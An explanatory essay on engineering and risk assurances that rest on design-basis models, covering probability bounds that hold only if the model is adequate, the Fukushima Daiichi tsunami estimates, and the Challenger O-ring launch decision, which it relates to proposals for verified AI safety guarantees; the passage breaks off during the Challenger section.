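# When reality exceeded the design basis: engineering and financial assurances that failed, and what they mean for AI safety guarantees

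## What a design basis assures

An engineering assurance is a reasoned claim that a system will not do unacceptable harm under stated conditions. Engineers make such claims about reactors, aircraft, bridges and spacecraft, and banks make similar ones about how much money a portfolio can lose. Nobody can test a dam against every flood or a bank against every market, so the people who give the assurance describe the conditions they expect, often as a mathematical model, and then show that the system copes with them. Engineers have become very good at the second step. In some of the best-known disasters in these fields, the analysis was careful within its model, but the model left out conditions that then occurred.

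### Design basis, margin and validated range

Much of the vocabulary comes from nuclear power, where regulators have had to write down their definitions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* (2022) defines the design basis as the range of conditions and events that designers explicitly take into account, following established criteria, so that a facility can withstand them without exceeding authorised limits. A design-basis event is one event in that range, such as an earthquake of a given strength. An exceedance is an actual condition or event outside that range. A plant may well survive an exceedance, but nobody has shown that it will.

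Suppose a coastal town wants a sea wall. Its engineers have sixty years of tide-gauge readings, in which the highest surge was 3.2 metres above normal sea level. They fit a statistical curve to the yearly maxima and extend it to estimate that a surge of 5 metres or more has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any one year. The 5-metre surge becomes the design-basis event, and the town builds the wall to 6 metres.

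The extra metre may not all be margin. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards* (2024) defines design margin as the gap between the severity of the design-basis event and the severity at which the plant could start to lose a safety function. If the concrete cracks under 5.5 metres of water, the town has half a metre of margin, whatever the height of the crest. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has pointed out that "safety margin" sometimes means the distance between the limit a regulator accepts and the point where a barrier stops working. The broad sense of margin, strength or capacity beyond what the design basis requires, is the useful one for comparing reactors with aircraft and banks.

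Real margin comes largely from conservative assumptions, which err towards predicting more harm than will occur. For example, the town's engineers might assume weaker concrete than the supplier delivers. The IAEA explains that a traditional design process accumulates such assumptions without measuring the margin they produce, and that measuring it takes a separate safety assessment. The agency now requires margin against external events more severe than those in the design basis, but its publications have offered very little numerical guidance on how much is adequate.

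The amount matters most near a cliff edge, a point past which a small further increase in a load makes the consequences far worse. Flooding is the plainest example. If a 6-metre sea wall holds, the town behind it stays dry with the sea at 5.9 metres, but at 6.1 metres water pours into the streets. For other hazards, the edge can be much harder to locate in advance.

Validation, in the IAEA glossary, means comparing a model's predictions with observations of the real system. The validated range is the range of inputs over which somebody has made that comparison. For the town, it stops at 3.2 metres. The design-basis surge of 5 metres is well outside that range, where no measurement directly supports the curve. The engineers had to extrapolate, as anyone who designs for rare events must. But the glossary says of waste repositories, which must work for longer than any test can run, that models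 "cannot be 'validated' for that which cannot be observed". It also separates validation from verification, which establishes only that a computer program correctly implements the intended model, so a fully verified program can still give the wrong surge height.

A list of design-basis events does not show how likely an accident is. Probabilistic risk assessment, which the IAEA calls probabilistic safety assessment, calculates accident probabilities from the probabilities of initiating events and component failures. Suppose the wall has a harbour gate, a surge high enough to come through it arrives once in ten years on average, and the crew fails to close the gate on 1 such occasion in 1,000. Floods through the gate then happen about once in 10,000 years. The analyst does the same calculation for every other route and adds up the results. For a reactor, the assessment has three levels: how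 often the fuel is damaged, how often the containment then fails and how much radioactive material escapes, and what harm this does to the public. The total covers only the scenarios that the analysts identified, so any route they missed adds nothing to it.

### A 1-in-1,000-year event in a 40-year life

A return period expresses a yearly probability. *100 year flood*, a public guide from the US Geological Survey, defines it as the average number of years between floods of a certain size. A 1,000-year surge has a 0.1% chance of arriving in any given year, whether or not one came the year before. The term is easy to misread as meaning that the surge will not come while the wall stands.

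To find the chance of at least one such surge in 40 years, work out the chance of escaping it every year and subtract from 1:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^40 = 1 − 0.961 = 0.039

That is about 4%. By the same arithmetic, a house on land that a 100-year flood would cover has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage, a figure given in USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*. If 25 towns on unconnected coasts each rely on such a wall for 40 years, the chance that at least one of them faces an event beyond the design basis is about 63%. So exceedances will happen somewhere even when everyone has chosen the design basis properly, and one exceedance does not by itself prove that anyone miscalculated.

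All of this assumes that the figure of 1 in 1,000 is correct. If the true yearly chance is 1 in 200, the chance over 40 years is 18%. According to the USGS, the accuracy of such an estimate depends on the amount and quality of the data, changes in land use and climate, and how well the data fit the chosen statistical distribution. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the agency's 90% confidence interval for the 100-year flood runs from 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet of water per second. That range is wide even though a 100-year flood is ten times as likely in any given year as the town's surge.

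### If the world lies within the model

Write M for the model together with everything it assumes about surges, concrete, gates and crews. The town's assurance, and every other one from a reactor licence to a bank's loss limit, then has the same logical form:

If the world lies within M, the probability of harm is at most p.

"Within M" means that the world behaves in one of the ways that M allows. Some proposals for AI safety also have this form. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that an AI system satisfies a safety specification with respect to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn such a model and verify their behaviour against it as they go.

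Calculation or proof can establish that the "then" follows from the "if". Whether the "if" is true is a separate matter, and it has its own probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to put the two together. Let X be the harm and A the statement that the analysis is sound. A safety report gives P(X | A), the probability of harm given that its own argument holds. The people behind the wall care about P(X), the probability of harm full stop. The axioms of probability connect them (the sign ¬ means "not"):

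P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Total risk is the risk if the analysis is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the analysis is unsound times the chance that it is unsound.

Suppose an analysis bounds the probability of harm at 1 in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its model is inadequate and a 10% chance of harm if it is. The case where the model is adequate contributes at most 0.000001 × 0.99 to the total probability of harm, or just under 1 in a million. The case where it is inadequate contributes 0.10 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. The total is therefore about 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the stated bound. Tightening the bound to 1 in a billion would lower the total by only about 0.1%, while halving the chance that the model is inadequate would cut it almost in half.

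Ord and colleagues consider an analysis sound if it has an adequate theory, an adequate model derived from that theory, and correct calculations. A theory or model is adequate if it can predict the relevant features at the precision the task needs, even if it isn't true in every detail. The probability that the analysis is sound is the product of the probabilities of the three parts, where the model's probability assumes that the theory is adequate. A computer-checked proof can bring the probability of correct calculations close to 1, but it doesn't raise the other two.

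The 1% and the 10% would have to come mostly from judgement. Ord and colleagues concede that accurate values are rarely available but argue that crude ones are enough to change the risk assessment. For the chance of a flaw, they cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 published papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound, because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. The estimate comes from biomedical papers, so it is a loose guide to sea walls and reactors. Their other argument applies more widely. Even with only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step, an analysis with 30 steps has about a 0.3% chance of containing a mistake. The risk of harm given a flaw is even harder to estimate, though conservative assumptions probably lower it, since many errors in a pessimistic model do no damage.

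One objection is that a possible flaw makes the estimate more uncertain but not higher, because the true risk could just as well be lower. Ord and colleagues accept this for ordinary risks, but reply that when the stated figure is extremely small, almost any other value is larger, so doubt raises the total. This reply seems right for a bound of 1 in a million and much weaker for a bound of 1 in 10. A second objection is that the exercise is hopeless because the chance of a flaw never reaches zero. But a further argument that does not depend on the first can make that chance much smaller. If two analyses each have a 1% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000. Two analyses of the town's surge that use the same tide gauge would not be independent, because an error in the gauge could affect both.

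### How the condition can be false

The identity does not specify what to look for. The "if" can be false in five ways, any of which could apply to the town's wall.

The simplest failure is an input beyond the range. The sea may rise above the 5 metres in the design basis. It may also stay below 5 metres but pass 3.2 metres, where the measurements end, and put forces on the wall that differ from those the extended curve predicted. The engineers have estimated the chance of the sea passing 5 metres, but not the chance that the curve is wrong.

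The model may also omit a mechanism. For example, waves may wash away the sand at the foot of the wall, so that it topples in a surge of 4 metres, well inside the design basis. Conservative values give poor protection against such omissions, because an engineer can make pessimistic assumptions only about quantities that appear in the model. Ord and colleagues similarly write that conservative estimates are not enough and that an estimate must be robust to errors in the theory, model and calculations.

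Multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components understates the risk that they fail together if their failures can share a cause. Suppose the town keeps two drainage pumps, and each fails on 1 in 100 of the occasions when the town needs it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together on 1 occasion in 10,000. Now suppose one in ten of each pump's failures is what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which a single event, such as the loss of a shared power line, stops both pumps. Both then fail on about 1 occasion in 1,000, roughly ten times as often as if the failures were independent.

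An assurance can also be correct when engineers sign it and become false later, with no change to the paperwork, because the system or its environment has changed. A flood wall can settle into the mud, or a harbour authority can dredge a deeper channel that makes surges higher. The USGS warns that the level of a 100-year flood can change as reservoirs are built, ground is paved and the climate shifts.

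Finally, someone may search for the gap. A harbour gate with a faulty latch might go decades before a storm surge forces it open, but a person who wants to flood the town can walk along the wall until they find that gate, then wait for a high tide. How often the latch would fail in random storms has little bearing on what that person can do. In the identity, the risk of harm given a flaw moves towards 1. Raising it from 10% to 100% in the worked example raises the total from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, while the analysts' own bound stays at 1 in a million.

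## Fukushima Daiichi and its design tsunami

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) faced the same problem as the imaginary town at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant with six reactors on Japan's Pacific coast. It had to choose a tsunami to design for, and it relied on a few centuries of records. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the coast caused a tsunami that reached the plant at a height of 13.1 metres, more than four times the height in its licence. Three reactors melted down. Before the earthquake, TEPCO had raised its own estimate twice, and one of its trial calculations had given a water height of 15.7 metres on part of the site.

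### From 3.122 metres to 6.1 metres

The design tsunami height in the plant's licence came from a tide gauge at Onahama port, 50 kilometres south of the site. In 1960 a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile, the largest on record, sent a tsunami across the Pacific. The water at Onahama rose to 3.122 metres above the local reference level used by the plant's engineers, which is 0.74 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. TEPCO adopted the figure in 1966, and it was still the licensed design height when the tsunami struck in 2011, according to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). The tsunami researchers Synolakis and Kânoğlu remark in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (2015) that an estimate to the nearest millimetre gave a false sense of accuracy.

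The site was a bluff about 30 metres high. TEPCO cut it down to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres for Units 5 and 6, and put the seawater pumps on a shelf at 4 metres. Lowering the site made it easier to bring in equipment by sea and pump seawater to the reactors. It also put the buildings closer to bedrock, which reduces shaking. The design tsunami was 3.122 metres high, so ground at 10 metres seemed to offer almost 7 metres of margin.

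Engineers elsewhere also worked from historical records in the 1960s, but the IAEA explains that common international practice compensated for short records by assuming an earthquake larger than the largest on record and placing it at the point closest to the site. Where local records were thin, engineers could also use records from geologically similar regions. The earthquakes in Chile in 1960 (magnitude 9.5) and Alaska in 1964 (magnitude 9.2) both occurred on the same belt around the Pacific as the Japan Trench, where the Pacific plate slides beneath Japan. TEPCO based its design wave on the Chilean earthquake but did not assess the effects of a magnitude 9 earthquake in the trench next to the plant.

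The next estimate came from a much more sophisticated procedure. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002) became the standard for the country's nuclear utilities. The method divides the sea floor into source regions, including eight along the Japan Trench and the southern Kuril Trench to its north. It assigns each region a maximum earthquake equal to the largest in its historical record. The society's subcommittee reasoned that where earthquakes recur along a plate boundary, the largest in each region "would have already occurred".

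The engineer next describes that earthquake as a rectangular fault that slips. Its size follows from two equations:

M₀ = μLWD

log₁₀ M₀ = 1.5 Mw + 9.1

Here L and W are the length and width of the fault, D is the distance it slips, μ is the rigidity of the rock, M₀ is the seismic moment in newton-metres, and Mw is the magnitude. The fault used for Region 7, off the Fukushima coast, is based on an earthquake in 1938. It is 100 kilometres long and 60 kilometres wide, and slips 2.3 metres in rock with a rigidity of 5 × 10¹⁰ newtons per square metre. This gives a moment of 6.9 × 10²⁰ newton-metres, which corresponds to magnitude 7.8. Each increase of one in magnitude multiplies the moment by 10^1.5, or about 32.

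Before using the simulation, the engineer checks that it reproduces past tsunamis. The geometric mean of the ratio of recorded to calculated heights along the coast should be between 0.95 and 1.05, and the geometric standard deviation should be below 1.45. So a model can pass even if its calculated heights at individual places are off by about 40%.

The engineer then does what the society calls a parametric study, which involves scaling the fault to the region's maximum magnitude, varying its position, depth and angles within reasonable limits, and simulating the tsunami from each version. The engineer takes the highest wave at the site as the design tsunami and adds the mean high tide. Finally, the engineer checks that the result exceeds every recorded and calculated historical tsunami at the site, and that the simulated waves together exceed the records from the coast nearby. The subcommittee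 reported that its design heights were on average twice the historical ones.

TEPCO ran 145 tsunami simulations for Fukushima Daiichi in 2002. The highest wave came from simulating the 1938 earthquake at magnitude 8 instead of 7.9, which gave a design height of 5.7 metres. The company raised pump motors on the lower shelf and made some buildings watertight. In 2009 it repeated the calculation with newer sea-floor and tide data, got 6.1 metres, and raised the pumps again. It did all this voluntarily. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), knew of the new estimates but never formally reviewed them, and the design height in the licence stayed at 3.122 metres.

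### The gap in the trench

The subcommittee's map showed large earthquakes close to the trench both north and south of Fukushima. The northern ones struck in 1896 (magnitude 8.3) and 1933 (8.6), and the southern one in 1677 (8.2). There was no record of a large earthquake in the stretch of trench directly in front of the plant, so the map had no source there. Region 7, nearer the coast, had a maximum magnitude of 7.9.

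The error lay in the choice of earthquakes, and the 145 runs could not correct it because they only varied the position and tilt of earthquakes the engineers had already accepted. None of the runs put a great earthquake in the gap. The subcommittee acknowledged that it did not treat uncertainty about magnitude directly and relied on the parametric study to cover it. That allowance may have been reasonable for an earthquake somewhat larger than the one on record, but a magnitude 9.0 earthquake has about 32 times the seismic moment of a magnitude 8.0.

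The final check was weak for the same reason. It required the design height to exceed the historical tsunami heights, but the earthquakes in the model came from the same historical record. Where that record was nearly blank, a low design height could pass easily, and even twice the historical height was not very high. Agreement between the model and the record therefore added little evidence, as when two analyses of the town's surge use the same tide gauge.

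The model also didn't account for waves from different parts of the same rupture reinforcing one another. The 2011 rupture was so long that it produced several trains of waves, and some arrived at Fukushima Daiichi almost in step. They did not reinforce one another at Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant on this coast, where the tsunami was 9.1 metres high. According to the IAEA, nobody had realised before 2011 that this could happen. The agency still concluded that the method could produce conservative heights when its users assumed a large enough earthquake in the trench off Fukushima. Leaving out such an earthquake therefore seems to have mattered far more than ignoring how the waves could combine.

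### What TEPCO had calculated by 2011

TEPCO did eventually model an earthquake there. In July 2002, five months after the civil engineers published their method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion released a long-term evaluation concluding that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along the trench, including the part with no such earthquake on record. TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a timeline of its decisions, shows that the company left the matter to the civil engineers, who took it up in their work on probabilistic methods between 2003 and 2005.

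In 2006 TEPCO used a prototype of those methods to estimate the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at the site, and got a range of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million. The company presented the result at a conference as a test of the method, not as the real frequency. It was right to be careful. If an analyst had given a 10% chance that such waves come once in 1,000 years, that possibility alone would have added 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, to the yearly chance, which is ten times the top of TEPCO's range. That figure also matches the recurrence period of about 10,000 years that the IAEA describes as the usual standard for such hazards.

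TEPCO's best-known calculation came in 2008. The government body had supplied no detailed fault model, so TEPCO took the fault model for the 1896 earthquake, which had produced a 38-metre tsunami farther north, and placed it in the trench off Fukushima. In the simulation, the water reached 8.4 to 10.2 metres at the seawater pumps, 13.7 metres at the northern part of the site and 15.7 metres at the southern part. The 8.4 to 10.2 metres and the 15.7 metres come from the same run, though accounts sometimes quote one and sometimes the other as TEPCO's forecast.

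A second trial calculation used the Jōgan earthquake of 869, which the seismologist Kenji Satake and colleagues had reconstructed from sand and mud that the tsunami left inland. Their model gave a wave height of 8.7 to 9.2 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. A 9-metre wave would not have flooded the main site, but it would have submerged the pumps that cooled the reactors and the diesel generators. TEPCO had raised the pump motors to withstand a wave of about 6 metres.

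| Year | Assumed earthquake | Height at the plant (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chile, 1960, from a tide gauge | 3.122 |
| 2002 | Off Fukushima, 1938, raised to magnitude 8 | 5.7 |
| 2008 | Fault of 1896, moved to the trench off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 at the pumps, 15.7 at the southern part |
| 2008 | Jōgan, 869 | 8.7–9.2 |
| 2009 | As in 2002, with newer sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 |
| 2011 | Actual event, magnitude 9.0 | 13.1, with water up to 15.5 on the site |

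TEPCO asked the civil engineers to review the source models and looked for traces of the Jōgan tsunami. Of five boreholes along the coast near its two plants, only the two to the north contained tsunami deposits. The company judged this partly inconsistent with Satake's model and proposed more surveys. TEPCO had removed a high cliff that used to stand at the plant's location. A seismologist on the investigation committee later pointed out that the location had no record of great tsunami damage because of that cliff, in remarks that Synolakis and Kânoğlu quote from the *Wall Street Journal*.

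The company took no interim measures against the higher waves while it waited. The IAEA lists its reasons. There was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, and Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 credible in the trench. The civil engineers' method was the accepted standard. The government's Central Disaster Management Council had declined to assume an earthquake where none had occurred before, and the prefectures' disaster plans also omitted one. The company also said the Jōgan tsunami needed more study. These reasons were not frivolous, but they all supported waiting for better evidence about the wave while the plant remained unchanged.

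NISA also moved slowly. In 2006 it asked operators to recheck their plants under new earthquake guidelines, but it did not expect the tsunami part of Fukushima Daiichi's recheck until 2016. Synolakis and Kânoğlu write that TEPCO reported its 2009 tsunami estimate of 6.1 metres to NISA on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

### The cliff edge

The earthquake exceeded the design basis as well. At Unit 2 the east–west shaking reached 550 gal (1 gal is 1 centimetre per second squared), a quarter more than the 438 gal TEPCO had calculated in its 2008 reassessment and more than twice the original design value. Yet the IAEA concluded that the shaking did no serious harm to the plant's safety. Japanese designers calculated seismic loads in several ways and built for the worst result, which left a good deal of margin.

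At Fukushima Daiichi's main site, the danger from flooding rose sharply once water passed ground level, at about 10 metres, because it could then run through openings into basements full of electrical equipment. The earthquake had lowered the ground to about 9.3 metres before the waves came.

The first wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake and the second about 10 minutes later. The operating reactors had already begun to shut down, but reactor fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling for months. All six power lines to the plant were out of action, so the diesel generators had started. The tsunami then disabled 12 of the 13 generators.

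Most of the generators stood in basements and depended on shoreline pumps for cooling. The tsunami disabled twelve generators, a common-cause failure. The remaining generator supplied Units 5 and 6, where the ground was 3 metres higher. Workers improvised connections so that it could serve both reactors, and both survived.

Unit 1 lost its cooling after several hours, Unit 3 after 36 hours and Unit 2 after 71 hours. The plant had also lost battery power, so the staff wired up car batteries to read their instruments. The first hydrogen explosion came about a day after the earthquake. More than 20,000 people had still not returned home by September 2026, according to *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

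### Onagawa, on higher ground

The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres to the north and closer to the earthquake, was hit by a tsunami of about the same height and shut down safely. In 1968 an in-house committee at its owner, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, interviewed local people and concluded that the largest likely tsunami was about 3 metres, an even lower initial estimate than TEPCO's. But the committee also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, and it set the ground level at 14.8 metres even though it did not know how high either had been at the site.

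Later estimates for Onagawa rose towards that level. A simulation of the 1611 tsunami gave 9.1 metres in 1987, and the civil engineers' method gave 13.6 metres in 2002. The actual wave was 13.8 metres by the IAEA's figures and about 13 by Synolakis and Kânoğlu's. The method that produced 5.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi therefore came very close at Onagawa, where the sea floor nearby had a long record of great earthquakes. Its accuracy there was little evidence that it would be accurate at a plant where the earthquake record had a gap.

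Onagawa's escape was narrow. The earthquake lowered the ground there by about a metre, to 13.8 metres, leaving it between zero and 0.8 metres above the tsunami's peak. Seawater still entered a reactor building's basement through a pump conduit. The plant lost two of its eight diesel generators, but one of its five outside power lines kept working.

The comparison is not entirely fair to TEPCO. Onagawa stands on a coast of narrow inlets that amplify tsunamis, and Tohoku Electric's engineers knew that the region had suffered enormous ones. TEPCO's coast was straight, and the waves recorded there were much lower. But Tohoku Electric had no better forecast when it chose the plant's ground level, so it left a large margin for what it did not know, and that margin was just big enough.

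A smaller decision helped at Tokai Daini, a plant about 100 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi. Its operator had adopted a tsunami scenario from the local prefecture, raised the plant's design tsunami height from 4.9 to 5.7 metres, and built a new wall around the seawater pumps. Workers finished the wall on 9 March 2011. Two days later a wave of about 5.4 metres arrived, and two of the three diesel generators kept running.

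### Could TEPCO have foreseen it?

Synolakis and Kânoğlu have no doubt that the accident was preventable. A 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis already listed the Jōgan earthquake at about magnitude 8.6 and cited 19 earlier studies of it. The seismologist Masataka Ando had argued that great earthquakes on a plate boundary vary in size, so the last one may not be the largest possible. Other papers had cited that work 369 times by the end of 2010. Synolakis and Kânoğlu write that best practice was to assume the largest known earthquake could strike anywhere along the coast, which would have given Fukushima Daiichi a design earthquake of at least magnitude 8.2. They find it inconceivable that plants so close together had different design earthquakes.

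They also ask why TEPCO applied no safety factor to flooding, when engineers commonly multiply the design ground motion by 1.5. The question is fair, but that factor would not have saved the plant. It would have raised the design height from 6.1 metres to about 9.2 metres, still well below the actual wave. The choice of earthquake mattered much more. The IAEA largely agrees with them on this point, concluding that a conservative assessment using all the available data would have come close to the height reached in 2011.

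Japanese courts, however, have mostly found that TEPCO executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. In March 2025 the Supreme Court finalized the acquittals of two former executives charged with negligence over the deaths of 44 elderly patients during and after the evacuation. The court found that the 2002 long-term evaluation was not considered reliable enough for officials to predict a tsunami of that size, Newsday reported. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for four former executives to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, about $92 billion, in a shareholder suit. It held that the executives could not "be found to have had this foreseeability" before the earthquake, according to the Taipei Times. The court also found that the long-term forecasts were not "pressing data" that called for immediate measures, according to MarketBeat. The shareholders said they would appeal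 to the Supreme Court, TerraDaily reported.

Another dispute is whether acting on the forecast would have worked. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the government was not liable to evacuees, and lower courts have followed it since. When the Osaka District Court did so in September 2026, it cited a substantial possibility that the accident could have happened anyway, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). 张 reports the same ruling as finding that the accident would have been hard to avoid even if the government had regulated TEPCO. (The court did order TEPCO itself to pay about 90 million yen to 103 of the 221 plaintiffs.)

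The 2008 simulation gives this argument some support, at least for a sea wall. TEPCO had modelled a magnitude 8.3 earthquake, and the real one ruptured a much larger area, about 500 kilometres by 200. The forecast of 15.7 metres was close to the 15.5 metres that the water reached, but it applied only to the southern part of the site. Along the shore in front of the reactors, TEPCO had forecast no more than 10.2 metres, but the tsunami reached 13.1. A wall built closely to the forecast heights could have been high enough in the south and too low in front of the reactors.

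Watertight rooms depend much less on where the wave comes from. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that TEPCO could have prevented the accident by making the main buildings and equipment watertight, and could have finished the work in about two years. The court pointed out that some rooms at Fukushima Daiichi and at other companies' plants already had such protection, according to the Asahi's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The High Court overturned the judgment in 2025. The shareholders had also suggested putting an emergency power source on higher ground. The IAEA accepts watertight doors and seals only as a backup to a dry site or a proper barrier, because engineers have to find and close every route that water could take.

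The evidence before 2011 was probably too weak to predict a magnitude 9 earthquake but strong enough to justify protecting the backup power. The courts had to decide whether particular people should have foreseen the tsunami and were legally bound to act, but an engineer can act on much weaker evidence than such a ruling requires. TEPCO could have moved a generator uphill without accepting the government body's forecast. The IAEA drew a similar lesson, that operators should take interim measures while they check new evidence of a hazard.

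### Planning for the wave nobody forecast

In the preface to the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016), the head of its nuclear committee conceded that the society's engineers and researchers had been unable to estimate the scale of the earthquake and tsunami. The society said that the design height was too low and that preparations for a tsunami above it were inadequate. It described the second failure as an equal or perhaps even greater problem.

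The society described this second failure in terms of defence in depth, the practice of arranging protection in successive layers so that if one fails, the next can cope. The IAEA defines five layers. At Fukushima Daiichi the tsunami defeated the third, which controls accidents within the design basis. The fourth, which manages accidents beyond the design basis, could not deal effectively with flooded buildings.

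A better tsunami model addresses only the first failure. The new edition calls for probabilistic estimates alongside the old approach and covers tsunamis not caused by earthquakes, but those estimates will also have gaps. Preparations for a tsunami larger than the design basis can still help when the estimate is wrong, provided the same flood does not disable them.

Japan rewrote its nuclear law in 2013 to address both failures. Operators must now take measures to stop an event beyond the design basis from becoming a major accident, and to stop a natural disaster from disabling several safety functions at once. They must consider volcanic eruptions and tornadoes as well as earthquakes and tsunamis. The law also applies new knowledge to existing plants, which is called backfitting. Before the accident, the regulator had no authority to impose new requirements or change a plant's design basis.

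In practice, this means several lines of protection against the same wave. An embankment keeps out the design tsunami. If a larger one overtops it, watertight openings should keep the buildings dry, and alternative equipment and power supplies should replace whatever floods. Evacuation plans are for when all of these fail.

Operators must also build separate backup facilities for serious accidents, and they have to shut down a reactor that misses its deadline. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, published by CNIC, a group critical of nuclear power, reports that TEPCO postponed the facilities for Unit 7 at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant to August 2029, nearly four years past the deadline. In June 2025 TEPCO switched its restart plans to Unit 6, whose deadline was September 2029. The regulator still depends on operators for much of its information about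 hazards, and the operator of the Hamaoka plant falsified its earthquake data.

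## Challenger and launching colder than ever before

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Space Shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning's launch would be far colder than any before it. They had one evening to act on that forecast, whereas TEPCO had more than two years to act on one it did not trust. The engineers advised waiting, but their managers overruled them. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven of its crew died. That June, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to a leaking joint in the right-hand booster.

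### A seal that had to move in time

Each booster was a stack of four steel segments filled with solid fuel. Workers connected the segments at the launch site, so engineers called the connections field joints. A Shuttle had six of them. At each joint, the rim of one segment slid into a groove in the next. Two rubber rings about 7 millimetres thick, called O-rings, ran around the joint one behind the other, and putty on the inner side shielded them from the burning gas.

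At ignition, gas pressure pushed on the putty, which compressed the air in front of it, and the air forced the first ring into the gap between the metal surfaces. But the same pressure bent the joint open and could widen the gap at the first ring by 0.74 millimetres within 0.6 seconds. Ideally, the ring sealed in the first 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, before the gap had opened much.

Cold rubber is slow to spring back. The commission found that a squeezed ring at 75°F (24°C) recovers its shape five times as readily as one at 30°F (−1°C). A cold ring can also stay flattened against the walls of its groove, which keeps gas from getting behind it and pushing it into place. This probably happened on Challenger, where the gap in the failed joint averaged only about 0.1 millimetres before ignition and squeezed the ring tightly. In small-scale tests with a gap that narrow, rings failed to seal at 25°F (−4°C)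 and sealed consistently only at 55°F (13°C) or above.

### How cold was too cold?

The coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, had a joint temperature of 53°F (12°C). The forecast for Challenger's joints was about 31°F (−1°C).

NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, considered the motor qualified from 40 to 90°F. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, argued that these limits applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was about 55°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, called that asinine. He said the fuel insulated so well that several hours at 100 below zero would change its average temperature by only a few degrees. So the motor could meet the limit however cold its rubber seals became.

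The coldest firing of a complete motor had been a ground test at 40°F in 1979, and its rings were undamaged. But the test motors lay on their sides, and workers had smoothed the putty before firing, which they could not do on a Shuttle. At 30°F, Marshall had only two tests of a ring in a laboratory device. The joint had therefore been validated under flight conditions only down to 53°F, 22 degrees above the forecast.

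### The flights nobody plotted

Thiokol presented its case in a teleconference at about 8:45 p.m. Engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold would delay sealing. In a bench test at 50°F, a ring that lost contact with the metal had not regained it ten minutes later. He also described the 53°F flight, when hot gas got past the first ring in two field joints and left jet-black soot. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F.

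Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. This was a reasonable objection to the evidence presented. The managers compared only the flights with damaged field joints, which took place at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Those temperatures show no obvious pattern.

The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are added, because they all launched at 66°F or warmer. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage. The commission reported damage on only 3 of the 20 warmer flights, but one of those 20 was never inspected because its boosters sank. That leaves 23 inspected flights, 7 of which had damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among those 7 is 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250.

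The pre-launch leak check does not account for the link between cold and damage. Workers tested the seals by pumping air between the rings, which could blow holes in the putty that later let jets of hot gas through. Thiokol raised the pressure of this check in early 1984, and all four cold flights came after the change, so the higher pressure, rather than the cold, could have caused their damage. But among the 15 flights checked at the higher pressure, damage occurred on all four cold ones and only two of the 11 warm ones. The same calculation gives odds of about 1 in 90 that all four cold flights would be damaged by chance.

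Nobody did this arithmetic that night. Marshall's managers asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he could not. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without such a rule.

Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Shortly afterwards the company recommended launching.

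Lund later told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that a booster was ready, but that evening it tried to show that the booster would fail, and "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved this, since the other five joints held. Requiring proof of failure meant that an untested temperature was treated as acceptable unless someone could show that the booster would fail at it.

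### Counting on the second ring

Thiokol's final rationale was that the first O-ring could survive about three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the second would seal if the first did not. The second ring's ability to seal had been in doubt for more than eight years.

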